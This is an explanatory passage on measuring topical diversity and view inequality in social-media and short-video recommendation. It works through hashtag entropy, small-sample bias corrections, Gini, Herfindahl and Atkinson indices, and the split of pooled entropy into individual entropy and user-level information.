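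A blocklist does not remove real topic hashtags from unrelated videos. Three teenagers in the dance-challenge study added #hairtutorials and #onlineclass to their dance videos, though none of them had posted hair tutorials or online classes. Because of such tags, *Learn the Facts About COVID-19* (2022) treated hashtags as unusable for identifying TikTok videos about the pandemic and checked a random sample by hand.

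In Weng and Menczer's data, from early 2013, only about 13 per cent of tweets had any hashtags. Hashtag entropy covers only those tweets, so if people tag football more readily than family news, it will misrepresent the topical breadth of tweets as a whole.

### Topics from text, sound and pictures

The alternative is to infer each post's topic from its content. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, rejected hashtag matching for their audit of TikTok because many videos lack hashtags, new hashtags keep appearing, and some users write in code to avoid suppression. They instead used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to classify whether each video was about cooking, fitness or sports betting, based on its description, hashtags and related text. The model's labels matched the majority view of four human raters about 94 to 96 per cent of the time. It missed about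 a fifth of the cooking videos, so the audit probably understates how much cooking the accounts saw. The raters were four of the paper's authors, and they judged the same text as the model rather than the videos, so a misleading description could have led both to mislabel a video.

Kaplan and colleagues needed only a yes or no for one topic at a time, but computing entropy requires a complete set of topics, which researchers often find with a clustering algorithm. This replaces the creators' influence over the labels with the analyst's. *Mapping the Climate Change Landscape on TikTok* (2025) turned descriptions and hashtags into embeddings and grouped similar ones into 45 clusters, which the researchers then merged by hand into 26 topics. The merging lowered the maximum possible entropy from 5.5 bits to 4.7. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used sound and images instead of text, and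 the researchers chose 100 clusters after inspecting the results themselves.

Checking a classifier against hashtags can't settle which is better at identifying a video's topic, because if the classifier finds no sign of a topic in a video that carries the hashtag, either one could be wrong. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a test on TikTok videos collected under 24 hashtags, with some of the hashtags removed so that the classifier couldn't simply match them. The classifier did well on mental health and violence, but less well on some material about eating disorders and self-harm.

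*Synchronization between media followers and political supporters* directly compares hashtag entropy with topic entropy, where each topic is a group of hashtags. Hashtag entropy fell sharply when attention turned to the war in Ukraine. Topic entropy was generally less sensitive, and how it changed depended on how the researchers grouped hashtags into topics. They describe hashtag entropy as a measure of the diversity of vocabulary on the platform. This is more accurate than calling it topical breadth, because during a crisis people may settle on one hashtag for a subject they had already been discussing under ten.

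### Why heavier users look more diverse

Researchers usually put the shares they observe straight into the formula, which gives what statisticians call the plug-in estimate. This estimate is too low on average. Suppose a user's feed is half chess and half cooking, so its true entropy is 1 bit, and a researcher samples two videos from it. Half the time both videos are on the same topic and the measured entropy is zero. The rest of the time it is 1 bit, so the average is 0.5 bits. With four videos the average is 0.78 bits.

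The size of the shortfall follows from the curve of the function −p ln p. In a sample of N independent events, the observed share of a topic scatters around its true share p with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The curve bends downwards with a curvature of 1/p, so the scatter lowers its average value by about half the curvature times the variance:

½ × (1/p) × p(1 − p)/N = (1 − p)/(2N)

Adding this up over K topics, whose shares sum to 1, gives

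shortfall ≈ (K − 1)/(2N) nats

A feed of 20 topics with a true entropy of 3 bits, or eight effective topics, illustrates how this affects comparisons between users.

| Videos observed | Shortfall (bits) | Measured entropy (bits) | Effective topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 2.73 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.99 | 7.9 |

A light user and a heavy user with identical feeds would appear to differ by more than one effective topic. The same effect can occur over time. In *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, Wang and Chang (2026) measured retweet entropy over a period when the average user's retweets rose from 13 to 43 a year. That increase would have raised the measured entropy even if nobody's interests had changed.

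### Correcting the shortfall

The simplest remedy is to compare samples of equal size. In *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles*, Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) studied which websites people at Indiana University reached from search engines, email and social media. Measured entropy rose with the number of clicks before levelling off, at a different rate for each source, so they drew the same number of clicks from each. They used 50,000 clicks a month when analysing all websites and 1,000 when analysing only news sites. Social media still led to a less diverse set of websites than search did.

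Even with equal sample sizes, entropy is underestimated more for feeds with more topics (larger K). With 50 videos each, the estimate is about 0.06 bits too low for a feed of five topics and 0.42 bits too low for a feed of 30. Using equal samples makes the comparison fairer, but it still understates the gap between broad and narrow feeds and discards most of the heavy users' data.

Another remedy is to add the missing amount back. The Miller–Madow estimator adds (K − 1)/(2N) to the plug-in estimate. K, the true number of categories, is often unknown, so *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) uses the number observed in the sample, which is too low if the sample misses some. The Chao–Shen estimator accounts for unseen categories by using the hashtags that appear exactly once. If 30 of 100 observed hashtags appear only once, it estimates that unseen hashtags make up 30 per cent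 of the true distribution and scales down the observed shares to make room for them.

Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, compared six such corrections with the plug-in estimate on word frequencies in five languages. Words are a reasonable stand-in for hashtags, since both have a few very common items and many rare ones. No correction was best throughout. One that did well on samples below 2,000 words overestimated entropy on larger ones, where a Bayesian method called NSB was usually the most accurate.

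The choice of entropy estimator can change a published result. When Arora and colleagues repeated a study of the association between gendered nouns and the adjectives that describe them, using the NSB estimator nearly halved the effect, which fell from 20.5 to 10.5 per cent for Spanish. The effect remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

All these corrections need a reasonable amount of data. For a user with one observed video and 21 possible topics, the approximate formula gives a shortfall of 10 nats, though the entropy of 21 topics cannot exceed 3.04. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) gives a ceiling that holds for any sample size:

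shortfall ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1)/N) nats

For one video and 21 topics the ceiling is 3.04. The paper also shows that the plug-in estimate is reliable in general only when N is much larger than K. The best estimators do about as well with N events as the plug-in does with N ln N, so they need only 1,000 events to match the plug-in with about 6,900. This helps with 21 topics but does little for raw hashtags, since Weng and Menczer counted 27.9 million different hashtags in two months.

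Some corrections fail without giving an obviously wrong result. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tests several of them on a related quantity, the information that a neural network's internal states carry. When few samples repeated, Miller–Madow produced negative values, which are impossible, so the failure was easy to notice. When nearly every sample was unique, the other corrections gave plausible values that barely differed from the uncorrected ones. The same problem would arise for a user whose every video has a new hashtag.

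Feeds also violate the assumption of independent events. If an app shows chess videos in runs of five, 100 videos contain much less information about the user's overall mix than 100 separate draws would, so the true shortfall is larger than the formula predicts.

### Measures that weight topics differently

Entropy combines two properties that ecologists keep apart, the number of categories (richness) and the equality of their shares (evenness). *Ecological metrics of diversity in understanding social media* (2015) follows an ecological tradition in holding that a good metric should ideally measure only one of them. Hill numbers, also from ecology, show what each choice of weighting does. They are a family of effective numbers of topics:

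D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

A larger q gives more weight to common topics. At q = 0 the formula counts the topics present, and as q approaches 1 it gives the entropy version, 2^H. At q = 2 it gives the inverse of the Simpson index, Σ pᵢ², which is the chance that two posts drawn at random share a topic. For very large q only the biggest topic matters. The table compares the example feed with one that is 70 per cent chess and has 30 other topics at 1 per cent each.

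| Effective number of topics | Example feed | 70% chess, 30 others |
|---|---|---|
| Topics present (q = 0) | 4 | 31 |
| From entropy (q = 1) | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| From the Simpson index (q = 2) | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| From the largest share (q → ∞) | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The second feed is broader by the first two measures and narrower by the last two. Pariser worried that people would never hear of some topics, such as a war, so the count of topics suits his concern best. The largest share is the better measure for a parent worried that an app shows a child little except dieting videos.

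Category coverage is the number of topics a person watches divided by the number available. It is easy to explain, but it depends even more than entropy on how much a person watches. A single video is enough to cover a category, and someone who watches two videos a day can't cover many, whatever the recommender does. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) measures coverage at three category levels and compares users with the median. Over seven days, the share of users with a filter bubble by this test rose among those who watched fewer than three videos a day and stayed stable among the rest.

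None of these measures accounts for how similar the topics are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, point out that a listener who splits her time between two Beatles songs gets the same entropy as one who splits it between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. They used an embedding, trained on more than 850 million playlists, that places songs close together if people put them in the same playlists. For each listener, they averaged the vectors of the songs played, then calculated the songs' average cosine similarity to that mean vector. A score of 1 means that all the songs' vectors point the same way, and lower scores mean broader listening. With invented angles of 20 degrees between the Beatles songs and 90 degrees between the other pair, the scores would be 0.98 and 0.71.

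This measure is closely related to the Simpson index. If every topic were at right angles to every other, and all songs within a topic were identical, the score would be exactly √(Σ pᵢ²). The embedding also accounts for some topics being closer together than others. The score often agrees with the simpler measures, and its correlation with genre entropy at Spotify was −0.77 (negative because a high score means narrow listening). "Similar" here means only that people put the songs together. Spotify retrains the embedding every day, so Anderson and colleagues used a single day's version throughout. Otherwise, a listener's score could change even if her listening stayed the same.

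### How easily a user can leave a narrow feed

A feed that is narrow by the user's choice can have the same entropy as one that the app keeps narrow. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose telling the two apart by testing what happens when a user tries to broaden the feed.

A language model simulated 200 users, with tastes taken from real film ratings or book reviews. Each user went through eight rounds of recommendations twice, once trying to explore and once relying on the system and choosing what suited their existing tastes. The recommender retrained after every round. Bubble escape potential is the number of categories recommended to users when they explored, divided by the number recommended to the same users when they were passive, averaged over the rounds. A score of 1 would mean exploring made no difference.

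On the film data, an accurate recommender called TiCoSeRec scored 1.24 and random recommendations scored 1.35. More accurate systems generally scored lower. Replacing 30 per cent of an accurate system's recommendations with random ones lowered its score slightly, and the score recovered only when about 70 per cent were random.

Part of the 1.35 is probably a volume effect, much like the one that makes heavy users look diverse. Random recommendations don't respond to behaviour, so explorers and passive users should see equally many categories if they receive equally many items. But Feng and colleagues also set the explorers' activity to the highest level and the passive users' to the lowest, and people who browse more pages come across more categories. The ratio also doesn't measure breadth. A system scores 1.5 if it shows passive users two categories and explorers three, but only 1.2 if it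 shows them 20 and 24.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, kept the name but changed the formula so that they could test live apps. Their automated accounts imitated one of two real people for 400 steps, then reversed their viewing habits for another 400, so that videos they would have watched for a long time got a short look. The new score compares the shares of categories before (P) and after (P′):

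score = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(P′)

where M is the average of the two sets of shares. It runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete replacement. A feed that went from 80 per cent chess and 20 per cent cooking to the reverse would score 0.28, though its entropy would be 0.72 bits both times.

Scores ranged from 0.34 for one persona on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, to 0.11 for the other on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Small samples inflate this measure, so with 100 categories and 400 videos in each phase, even an unchanged feed would score about 0.09 on average. Because the measure compares an account with its own past, it also counts as escape any change in what the platform was offering.

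Kaplan and colleagues avoided that second problem on TikTok by copying the viewing history of one account to several new ones and running them at the same time. After 200 more videos each, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for copies that kept watching it and 16 per cent for those that skipped everything. For copies that marked cooking videos as "Not Interested", it was 4.75 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the feed of an account with no history. These percentages measure how far a user can reduce one topic, not how varied the feed is, since the videos that replaced the cooking could all have been about one other topic.

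## View inequality: how the Gini index tracks exposure concentration

Hashtag entropy is the same whether a thousand chess videos share the chess views equally or one video gets them all. To measure how unevenly views are spread across individual videos or creators, most researchers use the view-Gini, which is the Gini index applied to views. The statistician Corrado Gini devised the index in 1912, and economists mostly use it for incomes.

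### From the Lorenz curve to a number

The Gini index is calculated from a graph called the Lorenz curve, which ranks videos from least to most viewed and plots the share of all views that goes to the bottom 20 per cent, the bottom 40 per cent and so on. For example, if five videos have 1, 1, 2, 6 and 90 views, the bottom 20 per cent get 1 per cent of the views and the bottom 40 per cent get 2 per cent.

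| Videos, counted from the least viewed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all views | 1% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 100% |

If all five videos had 20 views, the curve would be a straight diagonal. Here it stays near the bottom and rises steeply at the end. Let A be the area between the diagonal and the curve, and B the area under the curve. The Gini index is A/(A + B), which equals 1 − 2B because the two areas always add up to one half. In the example B is 0.134, so the index is 0.73.

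Researchers usually skip the drawing and use a formula for sorted data, which *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies to exposure. If xᵢ is the number of views of the i-th least viewed of n videos, then

G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

For five videos the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the numerator is −4 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 360 = 366. Dividing by 5 × 100 gives 0.73 again. The maximum, reached when one video has every view, is 1 − 1/n. For five videos that is 0.8, so 0.73 is close to the maximum.

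A Gini of G is as unequal as a platform where a share 1 − G of the videos split all the views evenly and the rest get none. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2023) gives the case behind this rule, in which a recommender that shows everyone the same k items out of n has a Gini of 1 − k/n. A Gini of 0.73 therefore matches a platform where 27 per cent of the videos share all the views equally. The rule conveys how unequal the views are but not how they are actually distributed, which is rarely in such an even split.

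### Videos that nobody watched

Now add five videos with no views to the example. The Gini index rises from 0.73 to 0.87, though no view has moved. The old Lorenz curve now fits into the right half of the graph, which halves the area under it. In general, adding m unwatched videos to n others gives

1 − G(new) = (1 − G(old)) × n/(n + m)

The number of videos in the equivalent even split, n(1 − G), stays at 1.34. Readers can therefore remove the effect of unwatched videos if a paper reports n as well as G.

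Some theorists regard this sensitivity as a strength. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) assessed measures of unevenness against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. One criterion, nicknamed "Babies" in *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016), requires the score to rise when zeros are added to the data. This suits a study of creators' chances of being seen, because a creator whose video nobody saw has lost out. It is less suitable if half the catalogue consists of abandoned test uploads.

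Papers don't always make clear which items with zero exposure they count in the Gini index. Rampisela and colleagues include every item in the catalogue, even those the system never recommends. Yang and colleagues describe exposure concentration as evenness among "reached items", but the average exposure in their formula runs over all items. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, also report coverage, the share of available posts that at least one user was shown. With both the Gini index and coverage, a reader can tell whether a high Gini comes from posts that nobody saw or from inequality among the rest.

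### Other choices behind the number

The Gini index can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated across videos or across creators. Suppose every video on a platform gets ten views, but one creator posts 91 videos and nine others post one each. The Gini is 0 across videos and 0.81 across creators. If instead every creator has one popular video and nine that get few views, views are spread equally across creators but very unequally across videos.

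Elahi, Khosh Kholgh and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Recommender Systems on User-based and Item-based Popularity Bias*, found that measuring concentration across tweets or across authors could lead to opposite conclusions. They trained recommenders on 85 per cent of a dataset of 126 million Twitter engagements and compared the output with the original data. The recommenders spread engagement over more tweets but concentrated it on fewer authors, and the pattern held in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. This was an offline test, so no users responded to the recommendations.

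A platform also looks more unequal when it has few views per video. If all videos were equally appealing and each view landed on one of them at random, luck alone would produce a Gini of about 0.06 at an average of 100 views per video. The Gini would rise to 0.18 at ten views per video, 0.52 at one view per video, and 0.91 at one view for every ten videos.

Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, found the same problem in citations of scientific papers. They simulated papers in four tiers, from the top 1 per cent to the bottom 70 per cent, and made each paper four times as likely to receive a given citation as a paper in the next tier down. They kept these odds constant while the number of papers and citations grew as it had in reality between 1996 and 2014, and the Gini index still fell. When they corrected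 the real figures by resampling, most of the apparent decline in citation inequality disappeared. A video app could likewise seem to become fairer simply because people were watching more.

Lengthening the time window has a similar effect, because each video collects more views. The window also determines which posts count as part of the catalogue. In Morini and colleagues' simulated network, only posts from the past 72 hours are eligible for recommendation. Counting last month's posts as zeros would raise the Gini even though the distribution of views among eligible posts would be the same.

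The length of the feed also limits the values the index can take. If each user sees ten different videos from a catalogue of 1,000, no video can receive all the exposure, and the Gini can't exceed 0.99. If 1,000 users see ten videos each from a catalogue of 40,000, at least 30,000 videos go unseen, so the Gini can't fall below 0.75. Rampisela and colleagues rescale the index so that 0 and 1 stand for the most equal and most unequal outcomes possible.

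A view-Gini, like a claim about narrowing, needs a baseline. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* compared the tweets posted by accounts that participants followed with the tweets participants were shown. Across those accounts, the Gini was 0.72 for tweets posted and 0.83 for tweets shown. Most of the inequality was therefore already present in the posted tweets, because some people tweet far more than others.

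### What the index leaves out

The Gini index does not depend on who gets the views. If the most popular creator and the least popular one swapped audiences, the index would stay the same. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, illustrate this with six people in two groups. Swapping the shares of two people removes the gap between the groups' averages but leaves the Gini at 0.25. Moving resources only between members of the same group lowers the Gini to 0.21 without changing the gap.

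The index also can't show whether the most-viewed items deserve their views. One way to find out is to compare a ranking with a random order, as *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* did in experiments where people voted for stories. In a random order every story got the same attention, so the Gini of votes reflected only differences in appeal. Ordering stories by popularity produced much greater inequality, because the order hardly changed after the first 50 voters and the early leaders kept the best positions.

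Other measures compare an item's exposure with its relevance to users. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) calls these joint measures and distinguishes them from measures that use exposure alone, such as the Gini index. Joint measures depend on accurate estimates of relevance, and a platform that infers relevance from engagement will tend to underestimate the relevance of videos it seldom shows.

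A weekly Gini also does not show whether the same creators get the most views each week. Suppose two creators split the views 90 to 10 in one week and 10 to 90 in the next. The Gini is 0.4 in each week but zero over the fortnight. If the same creator had led both weeks, the fortnightly Gini would also be 0.4. Comparing short and long windows can reveal turnover, although part of any fall in the Gini comes from the larger number of views in the longer window. On Twitter, Zhu and Lerman (2016), in *Attention inequality in social media*, found that success tended to last. Accounts that drew many mentions and retweets were more likely to gain followers, while those that drew few were likely to lose them. The top fifth of users had over 96 per cent of all followers.

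The Gini index also doesn't measure topical diversity. If ten videos get all the views, the index is the same whether all ten are about chess or each covers a different subject.

### Three quantities that researchers call Gini

The Gini index formula works on any list of non-negative numbers, and researchers who study recommenders apply it to at least three kinds. A Gini index in a paper on recommenders may therefore be unrelated to the views that different videos receive.

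| Numbers in the formula | A score of 0 means | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Each video's or creator's views | All have the same number of views | A few have most of the views |
| One user's plays of each item she played | She played each item equally often | She played a few items far more than the rest |
| Each user's topic diversity | All users have equally broad, or equally narrow, feeds | Some users have much broader feeds than others |

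Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, calculate a collective Gini across all items and an individual Gini for each user. They treat a lower score as greater diversity, but the individual Gini can mislead because it covers only items the user has consumed. A listener who plays a single song all year scores 0, which implies perfect diversity. If she then plays nine new songs once each and her favourite 91 times, her score rises to 0.81. Barlacchi and colleagues warn that in one simulation the individual Gini fell without any real exploration, because listeners spread their plays more evenly over what they already knew.

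Inequality in diversity differs from view inequality because it measures how much the variety of topics in people's feeds differs from user to user. Wang and Chang simulated five topics spreading from 20 media accounts to 989 users, and tracked both the users' average entropy and how unequal their entropies were. Imbalances between topics built up with each round of sharing, which lowered the average and widened the differences between users. However, average diversity can fall without inequality rising, since inequality in diversity would be zero if everyone's feed shrank to the same narrow range.

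*On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) uses another version, the Gini index of users' interaction counts. It measures whether a few heavy users supply most of the data. This is useful to know before training a recommender, but it gives little information about anyone's feed.

### Top share, Herfindahl and Atkinson

The simplest alternative to the Gini index is the top share, such as the percentage of views that goes to the top 1 per cent of creators. It does not measure how the remaining views are spread across the other 99 per cent.

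The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares, Σ sᵢ². It is the Simpson index applied to videos instead of topics, so it gives the chance that two views drawn at random went to the same video.

The Atkinson index lets the researcher decide how much the bottom of the distribution should matter:

Atkinson = 1 − (1/μ) × (average of xᵢ^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε))

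Here μ is the average number of views, and a larger ε gives more weight to the videos with the fewest views. At ε = 1 the formula uses the geometric mean, which is zero if any video has no views. The index is then 1 however the other views are distributed, so a platform with unwatched videos needs an ε below 1.

The table gives all four measures for the five example videos, for the same videos with five unwatched ones added, and for a catalogue in which each original video is matched by another with the same number of views.

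| Measure | Five videos | Five unwatched added | Every video has a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Share of the top 20% | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Herfindahl | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Atkinson (ε = 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The Herfindahl index depends on how many videos have a substantial audience, and unwatched videos don't affect it. The Gini index depends on the proportion of the catalogue that has a substantial audience, which can make it almost useless for detecting change in a large catalogue. If ten videos out of 1,000 share all the views equally, the Gini is 0.99 and the Herfindahl index is 0.1. If only five videos share them, the Gini rises to 0.995 while the Herfindahl index doubles to 0.2.

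The Gini index can barely move even when the Herfindahl index shows a large rise in concentration. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled viewing of about 7,000 titles on Netflix. They estimated that recommending the same popular titles to everyone would raise the Herfindahl index by 42.5 per cent but lower the Gini by 0.1 per cent.

### Testing the measures on Twitter's timeline

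In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) tested seven inequality measures using Twitter's own impression logs. Twitter recorded an impression when at least half of a tweet was visible for at least half a second. Researchers at LinkedIn had already used the Atkinson index to compare versions of their product, but this team, most of whom worked at Twitter, wanted to know which measure would be most useful to engineers.

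The data covered more than 100 million authors who tweeted in August 2021 and had at least one follower. The team included authors with no engagement as zeros if Twitter had selected at least one of their tweets for a timeline. It counted impressions, profile clicks, likes, retweets, replies and quote tweets separately. The Gini index was above 0.95 for all six, which is as unequal as if fewer than 5 per cent of authors shared the total equally and the rest received nothing. On each measure, the top 1 per cent of authors had more than 70 per cent of the total. Profile clicks were the least concentrated and quote tweets the most.

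The team then grouped impressions by the route each tweet took to the reader. Impressions were most evenly spread when readers followed the author, and most concentrated in a mixed category of recommendations from other accounts, which included suggestions based on recent searches. The more concentrated routes also favoured authors with more followers. The team attributes this to tweets reaching strangers through followers' activity, so that each new follower also opens a path to that follower's own followers.

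Among authors with few followers, impressions from the mixed category were far more unequal than impressions from followers, but among the biggest accounts there was almost no difference. Lazovich and colleagues took this to support the idea that fewer small authors get a chance to reach strangers. But authors generally got fewer impressions from the mixed category, so small authors would have many zeros there even if Twitter picked tweets at random, which could produce much the same pattern. The team also left open how much of the inequality came from the algorithm and how much from the network of followers.

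They rated the measures on eight criteria, including stability under resampling and whether non-experts could understand the measure. The top share did best, failing only because the figure for a whole platform can't be calculated from the figures for its subgroups. Ratios of the top to the bottom did badly because the bottom fifth of authors had no engagement of any kind except impressions, so most of the ratios required dividing by zero. The Gini index was stable but hard to interpret.

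The team also credited the Gini with being easy to build up from subgroups, because it mistakenly took the overall figure to be the average of the subgroups' figures, weighted by population. If half the authors have one view each and the other half have 99 each, the Gini is zero within each half, so the weighted average is zero, but the Gini for the whole platform is 0.49.

In a follow-up study, Ghosh and colleagues examined whether overall inequality goes together with gaps between demographic groups, which companies often lack the data to measure. They used 269 million tweets from about 175,000 US authors whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter records. Impressions weren't public, so they counted likes and retweets. For each day of 2021, they calculated the Gini index, the top 1 per cent share and the gaps between groups.

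On days when engagement was more unequal, the average gaps by gender, race and age also tended to be wider. The correlations reached 0.61 for single characteristics and 0.78 for pairs such as race and gender. Political affiliation alone showed no significant correlation. Ghosh and colleagues recommend inequality measures as a stand-in when demographic data are missing.

Viral tweets may account for part of this result. A tweet with a million likes raises both the day's Gini and the average for its author's groups. The measure of average gaps uses raw engagement counts, so it also grows with the day's total. A second measure, the ratio of the lowest group average to the highest, does not grow with the total, and its correlations with inequality were weaker.

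Other researchers have gone beyond measuring inequality and made equality part of the ranking objective. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes systems that balance ranking quality against more even exposure, so an extra view counts for more if it goes to a producer with ten views than to one with ten million. Lazovich has since proposed "algorithmic inequality" as a standard metric for studying how platforms amplify content. According to Northeastern University's *How do the world's most popular algorithms lead to bias*, research on amplification often does not define the neutral algorithm used as its baseline.

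## Reading the two measures together: a short-video simulation as the test case

A study that reports both hashtag entropy and the view-Gini can still miss a filter bubble, because neither figure depends on which user watched which video. Suppose an app has four users and 16 videos, four each on chess, cooking, travel and football. If each user watches all four videos on one topic, and no two users choose the same topic, every video gets one view and every topic gets a quarter of the views. The same is true if each user watches one video on every topic and no two users watch the same video. In both cases the view-Gini is 0 and the pooled hashtag entropy is 2 bits, even though each user sees only one topic in the first case and all four in the second.

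### Splitting pooled entropy in two

A researcher can tell these cases apart by also calculating entropy for each user. A simple identity connects the two levels:

pooled entropy = average individual entropy + information from knowing the user

The last term, called mutual information, measures how much easier it is to guess a view's topic when we know who was watching. A view of a topic with share p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. When each user has a topic of their own, chess accounts for a quarter of all views, so a chess view carries 2 bits of surprise. If we know the view came from the chess fan's feed, it carries no surprise, so knowing the user removes 2 bits.

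To write this in general form, let pᵤ(t) be topic t's share of user u's views, wᵤ the user's share of all views, and p(t) the topic's share of all views. Knowing the user reduces the surprise from −log₂ p(t) to −log₂ pᵤ(t), which saves log₂(pᵤ(t)/p(t)) bits. Averaging over all views gives

H(pooled) = Σᵤ wᵤHᵤ + Σᵤ wᵤ Σₜ pᵤ(t) log₂(pᵤ(t)/p(t))

A single view can be more surprising once the user is known, as when the chess fan watches a travel video. But knowing the user never increases the average surprise, so pooled entropy is never lower than average individual entropy.

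Ecologists use the same identity for forests, with plots of land in place of users and tree species in place of topics. Marcon, Scotti and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of the Partitioning of Shannon Diversity*, convert the terms into effective numbers, which multiply rather than add. For an app, the effective number of topics across all users equals the effective number per user times the effective number of audiences. The effective number of audiences is the number of equally large groups, with no topics in common, that would produce the same differences between users.

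| What the four users see | Pooled entropy | Average individual entropy | Information from knowing the user | Topics per user × audiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees only their own topic | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 × 4 |
| Each sees 70% their own topic and 10% each of the others | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 2.56 × 1.56 |
| Each sees all four topics equally | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 × 1 |
| All see the same single topic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 |

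Low individual entropy with high pooled entropy means that users are in separate bubbles. If both are low, everyone has the same narrow feed. If both are high and nearly equal, feeds are broad and similar, and nobody is in a bubble. High individual entropy with low pooled entropy is impossible, so low pooled entropy shows that feeds are narrow, while high pooled entropy can occur with either narrow or broad feeds.

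This is compatible with the survey *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023), which states that high individual diversity does not imply high diversity across the whole system, if individual diversity refers to topics and system-wide diversity refers to items. For example, if everyone watches the same ten hits on ten subjects, each user sees a range of topics, but all users together watch only ten videos.

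Homogenisation is a change over time or between algorithms, and it shows up as a fall in the information from knowing the user. It can happen whether feeds broaden or narrow. The four users' feeds become more alike if each user moves from one topic to all four, which also broadens the feeds, or if everyone moves to chess, which does not. If individual entropy falls while pooled entropy stays the same, feeds are narrowing in different directions, as Pariser feared. If both fall by the same amount, feeds are narrowing without becoming more alike.

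Anwar and colleagues split diversity in a similar way. Their inter-user and intra-user diversity add up to the variance of all the genres consumed if every user consumes the same amount. But their inter-user measure compares users only by their average genre. If one user watches genres 1 and 9 and another watches 4 and 6, both average 5, so inter-user diversity is zero even though they share no genres. The entropy of their pooled viewing is 2 bits, and knowing which user is watching reduces it by 1 bit.

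*Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) builds the comparison of mean individual and collective diversity into a general framework. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), an experiment on Spotify, reports diversity within users and across users separately. The two levels can move in opposite directions. In simulations on Amazon data by Barlacchi and colleagues, individual consumption became more diverse while collective consumption became more concentrated.

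### Weights and small samples

The identity holds only if the average and the pool give each user the same weight. Suppose a heavy user watches 90 videos spread evenly over four topics, including chess, and a light user watches ten videos, all about chess. Their entropies are 2 bits and 0, and the pooled entropy of the 100 views is 1.98 bits. Weighting users by their views gives an average of 1.8 bits, so knowing which user watched a video reduces uncertainty about its topic by 0.18 bits. Using the plain average of 1 bit instead would give a reduction of 0.98 bits and greatly overstate how much the two feeds differ. A researcher who wants to describe the typical user can weight users equally, but must do so in both the average and the pool.

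Small samples also exaggerate the differences between users, because measured entropy underestimates true entropy by more when fewer videos are observed. If 10,000 users have identical feeds covering 20 topics, and a researcher observes 50 videos from each, the individual entropies will be about 0.27 bits too low on average. The pooled entropy, based on half a million videos, will be almost exact. The researcher would mistake this gap of about 0.27 bits for a difference between users.

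Marcon and colleagues recommend correcting the pooled and individual entropies before subtracting one from the other. A separate check is to shuffle the views randomly among users, keeping each user's total the same, and repeat the calculation. Any information that remains after the shuffle is due to sample size.

An average can also hide large differences between users. If two of the four users see only chess and the other two see all four topics equally, the average individual entropy is 1 bit, the same as if every user saw two topics equally. A study of bubbles should therefore report the distribution of individual entropies, or at least how many users fall below a stated level.

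### A simulated short-video app

In a paper posted in March 2026 and revised in June, Zhang and colleagues report both hashtag entropy and view-Gini for the same simulated platform. They want to let companies test policies that would be risky or hard to evaluate on real users. Their simulator is a digital twin, a virtual copy of a system that is meant to respond to changes as the original would. It builds on OASIS, a simulator for up to a million agents, and has four parts.

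The User Twin contains the viewers and creators. Each user has an attention span, tendencies to like, comment and share, and a list of 50 numbers representing their tastes. Nine in ten are consumers who never post, while a small elite posts daily. The simulator moves a user's numbers towards those of a video when the user likes it or watches more than 80 per cent of it, and away when the user skips it within three seconds.

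The Content Twin represents videos as descriptions, without pictures or sound. There are 12 types of video, each with its own typical length and potential to go viral. For example, comedy videos last about 45 seconds and have a viral potential of 0.9, while news videos last about 55 seconds and have a potential of 0.3. Every video also has hashtags, a quality score and a "hook strength", which affects whether viewers stay past the opening seconds.

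The Interaction Twin simulates how a user responds to a video. A weak hook or a short attention span makes a skip more likely. If the user stays, the simulator draws a random watch time that depends partly on how well the video matches the user's tastes, and then determines whether the user likes, shares or comments.

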